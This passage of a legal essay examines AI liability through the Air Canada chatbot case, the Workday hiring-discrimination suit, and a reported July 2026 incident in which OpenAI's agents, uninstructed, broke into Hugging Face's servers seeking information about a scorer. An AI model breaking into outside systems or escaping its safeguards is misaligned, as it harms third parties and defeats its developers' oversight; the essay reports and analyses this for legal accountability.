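*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the tribunal's decision in that case as a small step beyond earlier law, which had concerned pre-programmed tools. The decision may not have gone beyond earlier law at all, since Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot could have been pre-programmed too. The tribunal's reasoning would be the same for a language model, because it depended on the airline's care in checking its website.

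### Workday as an agent of employers

The most important American case concerns whether a software company can be an employer's agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. He was turned down every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal laws against job discrimination cover both an employer and "any agent" of an employer.

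In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because nothing supported the allegation that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she found that Workday could plausibly be an agent, because employers had handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. On the facts Mobley alleged, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process". A company that merely sold an employer a spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if the employer used it to filter out everyone over 40. Lin saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

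The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of "disparate impact" proceed, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Such claims are much easier to bring over software, because nobody has to prove intent, either in the software or in its makers.

At this stage of the case, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The headline in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) therefore overstated the ruling when it said the court had held Workday to be an agent. Two years later, no court had decided whether Workday's software disadvantaged anybody, but the case had grown.

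| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The agency theory is plausible, and the disparate-impact claims continue |
| May 2025 | Other applicants over 40 may join the age claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period |
| July 2025 | The group includes people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024 |
| Early 2026 | Job applicants, and not only employees, may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law |
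| 22 June 2026 | Claims under California's own discrimination law may continue |

According to HR Dive, Workday argued before the early 2026 ruling that an older decision in favour of applicants had relied on courts deferring to federal agencies, which the Supreme Court has since forbidden. Lin disagreed. In June, she allowed the state claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Miller (2026) reported in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that these allegations were nationwide.

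Chang thinks Lin's theory is sound and proposes asking how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people outright, or if it only makes recommendations but recruiters almost never override them. The European court reached a similar result about SCHUFA's scores by asking how strongly lenders drew on them, though it didn't use the word "agent".

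Chang's hardest problem is that a legal agent must act under the principal's control, and employers can't see Workday's decision rules. He answers that employers keep the right to control Workday because they can reconfigure features, override a result or cancel the contract. The power to override individual decisions is more convincing evidence than the power to cancel, which a customer has with almost any supplier. California avoided much of the difficulty in October 2025, when its employment regulations defined an agent as anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through automated decisions.

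The alleged agent in the case is Workday, a company with money and lawyers, and its software is the means by which it acted. Chang's conclusion that "the algorithm was always the agent" therefore misdescribes the case. Whether Workday is an agent depends on whether employers rely on its software to reject applicants, not on how capable the software is, so even a simple scorecard could be enough. Employers can still be liable themselves under this theory.

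Other plaintiffs have avoided the word "agent". In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which makes recommendations to recruiters. They sued partly under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets Americans dispute their credit files.

### Who answers for the July attack?

The break-in at Hugging Face raised the same question for prosecutors and regulators. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), addressed it at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson called describing AI agents in human terms an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

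Ferguson is right that a company shouldn't escape liability by describing its software as independent. But the comparison doesn't fit what happened in July, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. If responsibility depended on giving such an instruction, OpenAI would have a good defence. A better comparison is a factory that runs a dangerous machine with the guards removed. The owner is responsible for injuries because of how the machine was run, even though nobody set it to hurt anyone.

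The "tool" label can also protect software companies. In 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing program could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a developer merely because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive, and the FTC withdrew the order after he became chair. The two positions are consistent, because OpenAI was running its own agents in July, while Rytr's customers would have posted the reviews. In both cases, calling software a tool puts responsibility on whoever uses it, who is not always its maker.

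A Georgia court reached a similar result in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), where OpenAI won a defamation case over a false statement from ChatGPT. The journalist who had asked the question recognised that the statement was false within about an hour and a half. Chang distinguishes this from Mobley's case on the grounds that the journalist still decided what to believe, while employers handed their hiring decisions to Workday.

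The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect people's data. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported that the FTC planned to demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Ferguson wanted to try existing law before asking for new legislation.

At a Senate hearing the following week, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm agreed that agents' actions aren't independent of their creators, but he identified a gap in existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers only people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission. The agents are not people, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended them to enter Hugging Face.

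Robert Morris didn't intend his worm to paralyse thousands of computers, but in 1991 the appeals court held that this was no defence, because he had intended it to enter them. That intent was enough because he had also decided where the worm should try to go. In the July 2026 break-in, the agents found the target themselves. Whether we call them tools or agents, the label doesn't give us a human who intended the break-in or make the software a defendant.

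California took a different approach when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A claim like this doesn't require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. OpenAI's best reply would be that no one could have predicted that agents would break into an outside company to learn about a scorer that didn't exist. California could answer that OpenAI had warnings in May and June, and that the company only needed to foresee some kind of escape.

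### The responsibility gap

OpenAI's possible defence resembles an argument that the philosopher Andreas Matthias made in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began from the common view that people are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and control it. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can predict the rules it will acquire. For some of the harm it does, no person will meet those conditions, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

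People can be at fault for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is at fault if it bites, even though they couldn't predict whom it would bite. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap in responsibility is not inevitable, because people choose whether to release systems they don't understand and can settle in advance who will answer for them. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), pointing out that holding people responsible takes several forms, and that someone can owe an explanation or a remedy without deserving full blame.

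These critics are persuasive about compensation. Employers already pay for harm their employees cause without the employer's knowledge, and in many places the keeper of a wild animal pays for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. A legislature could make AI developers liable in the same way. Victims would then have someone to claim compensation from, but some developers would have to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented.

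Matthias's argument is stronger for blame and punishment. If a company tests a model carefully and the model then does something of a kind nobody has seen before, it would be unjust to imprison an engineer for it. That leaves a gap in responsibility, but probably a small one, and each incident makes it smaller. After July 2026, no developer can plausibly say that it never imagined its agents attacking an outside system. Companies could also use Matthias's argument as an excuse, much as Nissenbaum feared with bugs, by claiming to be surprised by behaviour they had made little effort to look for.

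### Does liability depend on the word?

What the claimant has to prove matters far more than whether anyone calls the software an agent.

| Claim | What someone must prove | Whose state of mind counts? |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer gave up its right to refuse cover | It knew the facts and meant to | Its employees' |
| A contract is void for mistake | The other side knew of the mistake | The programmer's, or that of anyone running the program |
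| A company carelessly misled a customer | It failed to take reasonable care | Nobody's |
| A hiring practice had a disparate impact | It disadvantaged a protected group | Nobody's |
| Someone committed a hacking offence | A person intended the access | The accused person's |

Legal claims that depend on whether someone took enough care, or on the effects of their conduct, work about as well for a language model as for a price table. Claims that depend on what someone knew or intended get harder to prove as software makes more of the choices, because there may be no person who knew or intended the relevant thing. To solve this, a legislature would have to change what must be proved rather than how "agent" is defined. It could, for example, make it an offence to recklessly run a system that then breaks into somebody's computer.

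Calling software an agent could excuse its makers if the law also made it a person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the idea never became law. Their worry was reasonable, because a company could give such a "person" a small fund and leave victims to claim against that, much as it might now use a subsidiary with few assets.

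Calling software a "tool" can mislead investigators. An investigator who assumes that software does what someone told it to will search for a bad instruction, but no such instruction explained the July 2026 attack. To show that the attack was foreseeable, California will need evidence about the agents' goals, because it has to establish what OpenAI should have expected them to try.
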